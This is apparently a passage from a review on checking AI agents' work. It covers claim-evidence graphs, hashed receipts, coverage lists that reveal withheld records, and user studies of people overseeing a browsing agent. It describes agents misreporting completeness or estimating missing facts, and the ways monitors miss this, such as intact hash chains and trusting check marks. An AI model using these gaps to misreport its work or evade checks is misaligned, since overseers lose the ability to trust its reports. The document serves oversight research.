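| ClaimReceipt | Whether every run on a list fixed in advance has a record, and whether the records reproduce the reported results | Whether the list was right in the first place | Caught 11 of 11 test faults, with no false alarms in 8 controls |

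LEDGER links claims to evidence in a graph. In one example from Kim and colleagues, an agent added a function to a software library. The first version passed its tests, but the agent then noticed a problem with missing inputs, fixed it and added another test. The final status gave one passing result, while the graph showed which test covered which behaviour. But a language model groups the records and decides which ones support a claim, and Kim and colleagues warn that these choices can be incomplete or wrong. They treat the graph as an aid and keep the original records one step away.

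*Actions with Receipts* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different weakness. A genuine citation may belong to another claim or another run, even when the log is intact. Each receipt therefore ties together the exact words of the claim, the exact passage and version of the source, and a hash of the log up to the answer. In tests that attached evidence to the wrong claim, these joint receipts detected the mismatch 99.2% of the time, compared with 18.0% for a system with citations and a separate log. A coverage file could use the same method by storing a hash of each row together with the log entry it cites. An agent then couldn't take the pointer for a file it had read and reuse it for a file it hadn't.

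The receipts establish that a passage belongs with a claim, but not that it supports the claim, so Hu and colleagues check the two separately. In one test, the receipt check rejected all 144 records with damaged or altered parts, but the simple support check, which looks for shared words, accepted all 16 claims written to resemble a source that didn't support them. A stricter check for contradictions reduced the share of unsupported claims accepted from 32.3% to 7.3% on a separate set of 384 pairs. The method also depends on a trustworthy recorder, since a receipt can't correct a log that was wrong from the start.

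*ClaimReceipt* (Zhu and Chang, 2026) is the only one of the three designed to reveal missing records. It distinguishes sufficiency (whether the records are enough to recalculate a reported result) from coverage (whether they are all the records there should be). Before a test of 30 simulated sales between agents, Zhu and Chang signed a list of all 30. When they withheld the last record, the other 29 still formed an intact hash chain, so a check of the chain alone would have passed. ClaimReceipt compared the records with the list and returned "inconclusive coverage".

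Checking the coverage file against the folder listing is the same comparison and has the same limit. Zhu and Chang acknowledge that ClaimReceipt can't detect a sale that never reached the recording system. They also designed the 11 faults themselves, and one operator held all the keys, so their test provides little evidence of how the system would cope with someone determined to hide a record.

A coverage file contains different kinds of claim, and *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) proposes a sensible way to sort them for checking. Each claim is labelled with its type and the location of its evidence. Software retrieves the evidence, or rejects the claim if it can't. It then compares exact claims, such as a stored number, directly with the evidence, and sends interpretive claims to a model that sees only the claim and the cited material.

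In the billing-service audit, the overseer would check "read lines 1–310" by direct comparison, and would give the model "Skipped because no other file uses it" to check against the search results the agent cited. The model wouldn't see the rest of the agent's report, so a persuasive write-up couldn't affect the model's judgment.

### How well people check agents' work

Someone still has to read the results, and better displays don't necessarily help people find more errors. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company who checked the work of Magentic-UI, an agent that uses a web browser.

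In the first study, participants had the usual display of steps, summaries and screenshots. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts were wrong. In six of them, the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it, and only three of the six participants noticed. Another task was to find every tuna appetiser on a recipe site. One participant saw that the agent had returned five of the six recipes and decided this was probably good enough.

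The second study compared three shorter displays: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a summary with citations, and a checklist of the task's requirements with a list of the agent's assumptions. Participants judged 77% of answers correctly with the checklist, 63% with the summary and 57% with the flowchart. The comparison is rough because each display came with different tasks. But when participants wrongly accepted an answer, they often said the agent's process looked reasonable, and the flowchart made that process most prominent. One participant preferred the checklist because it showed what the agent could not find.

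For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built the checklist into the full display and linked each requirement to the evidence. Each participant judged four answers with the new display and four with the old one. Half of the answers were wrong.

| | Old display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Average confidence (1 to 7) | 4.17 | 4.60 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer | 3.64 | 4.82 |
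| Seconds taken when correctly rejecting an answer | 271 | 230 |

The difference in accuracy is 37 correct judgements out of 48 instead of 35. The published averages imply that participants accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each display. So the new display didn't help them catch more wrong answers, but it made them considerably more confident in the ones they accepted. With so few participants, the true effects could be quite different.

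Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green check marks next to completed requirements may have contributed to this confidence. The marks were based on the agent's own account, so a requirement the agent wrongly reported as complete still got a check mark. A coverage file full of rows marked "read" could reassure an overseer in the same way.

Every participant thought the agent hadn't been thorough enough on at least one task, but they had no good way to confirm it. One said they were trusting the agent to have searched completely: "I can only check like certain facts if they're right or wrong". A folder listing would solve this problem for a file review, but not for a web search.

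Other research summarised by Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich suggests that people don't check agents' work very closely either. In one study, four software engineers paid less attention as the task went on and overlooked details. In another, 17 developers said they relied on spot checks and rules of thumb rather than full reviews.

An overseer with limited attention should therefore see the exceptions first. In the billing-service example, software could list the 12 unsupported entries and the six missing files at the top, then the blanks and the skipped files. It could put the agent's status and the log's result in separate columns and show a check mark only where the two agree.
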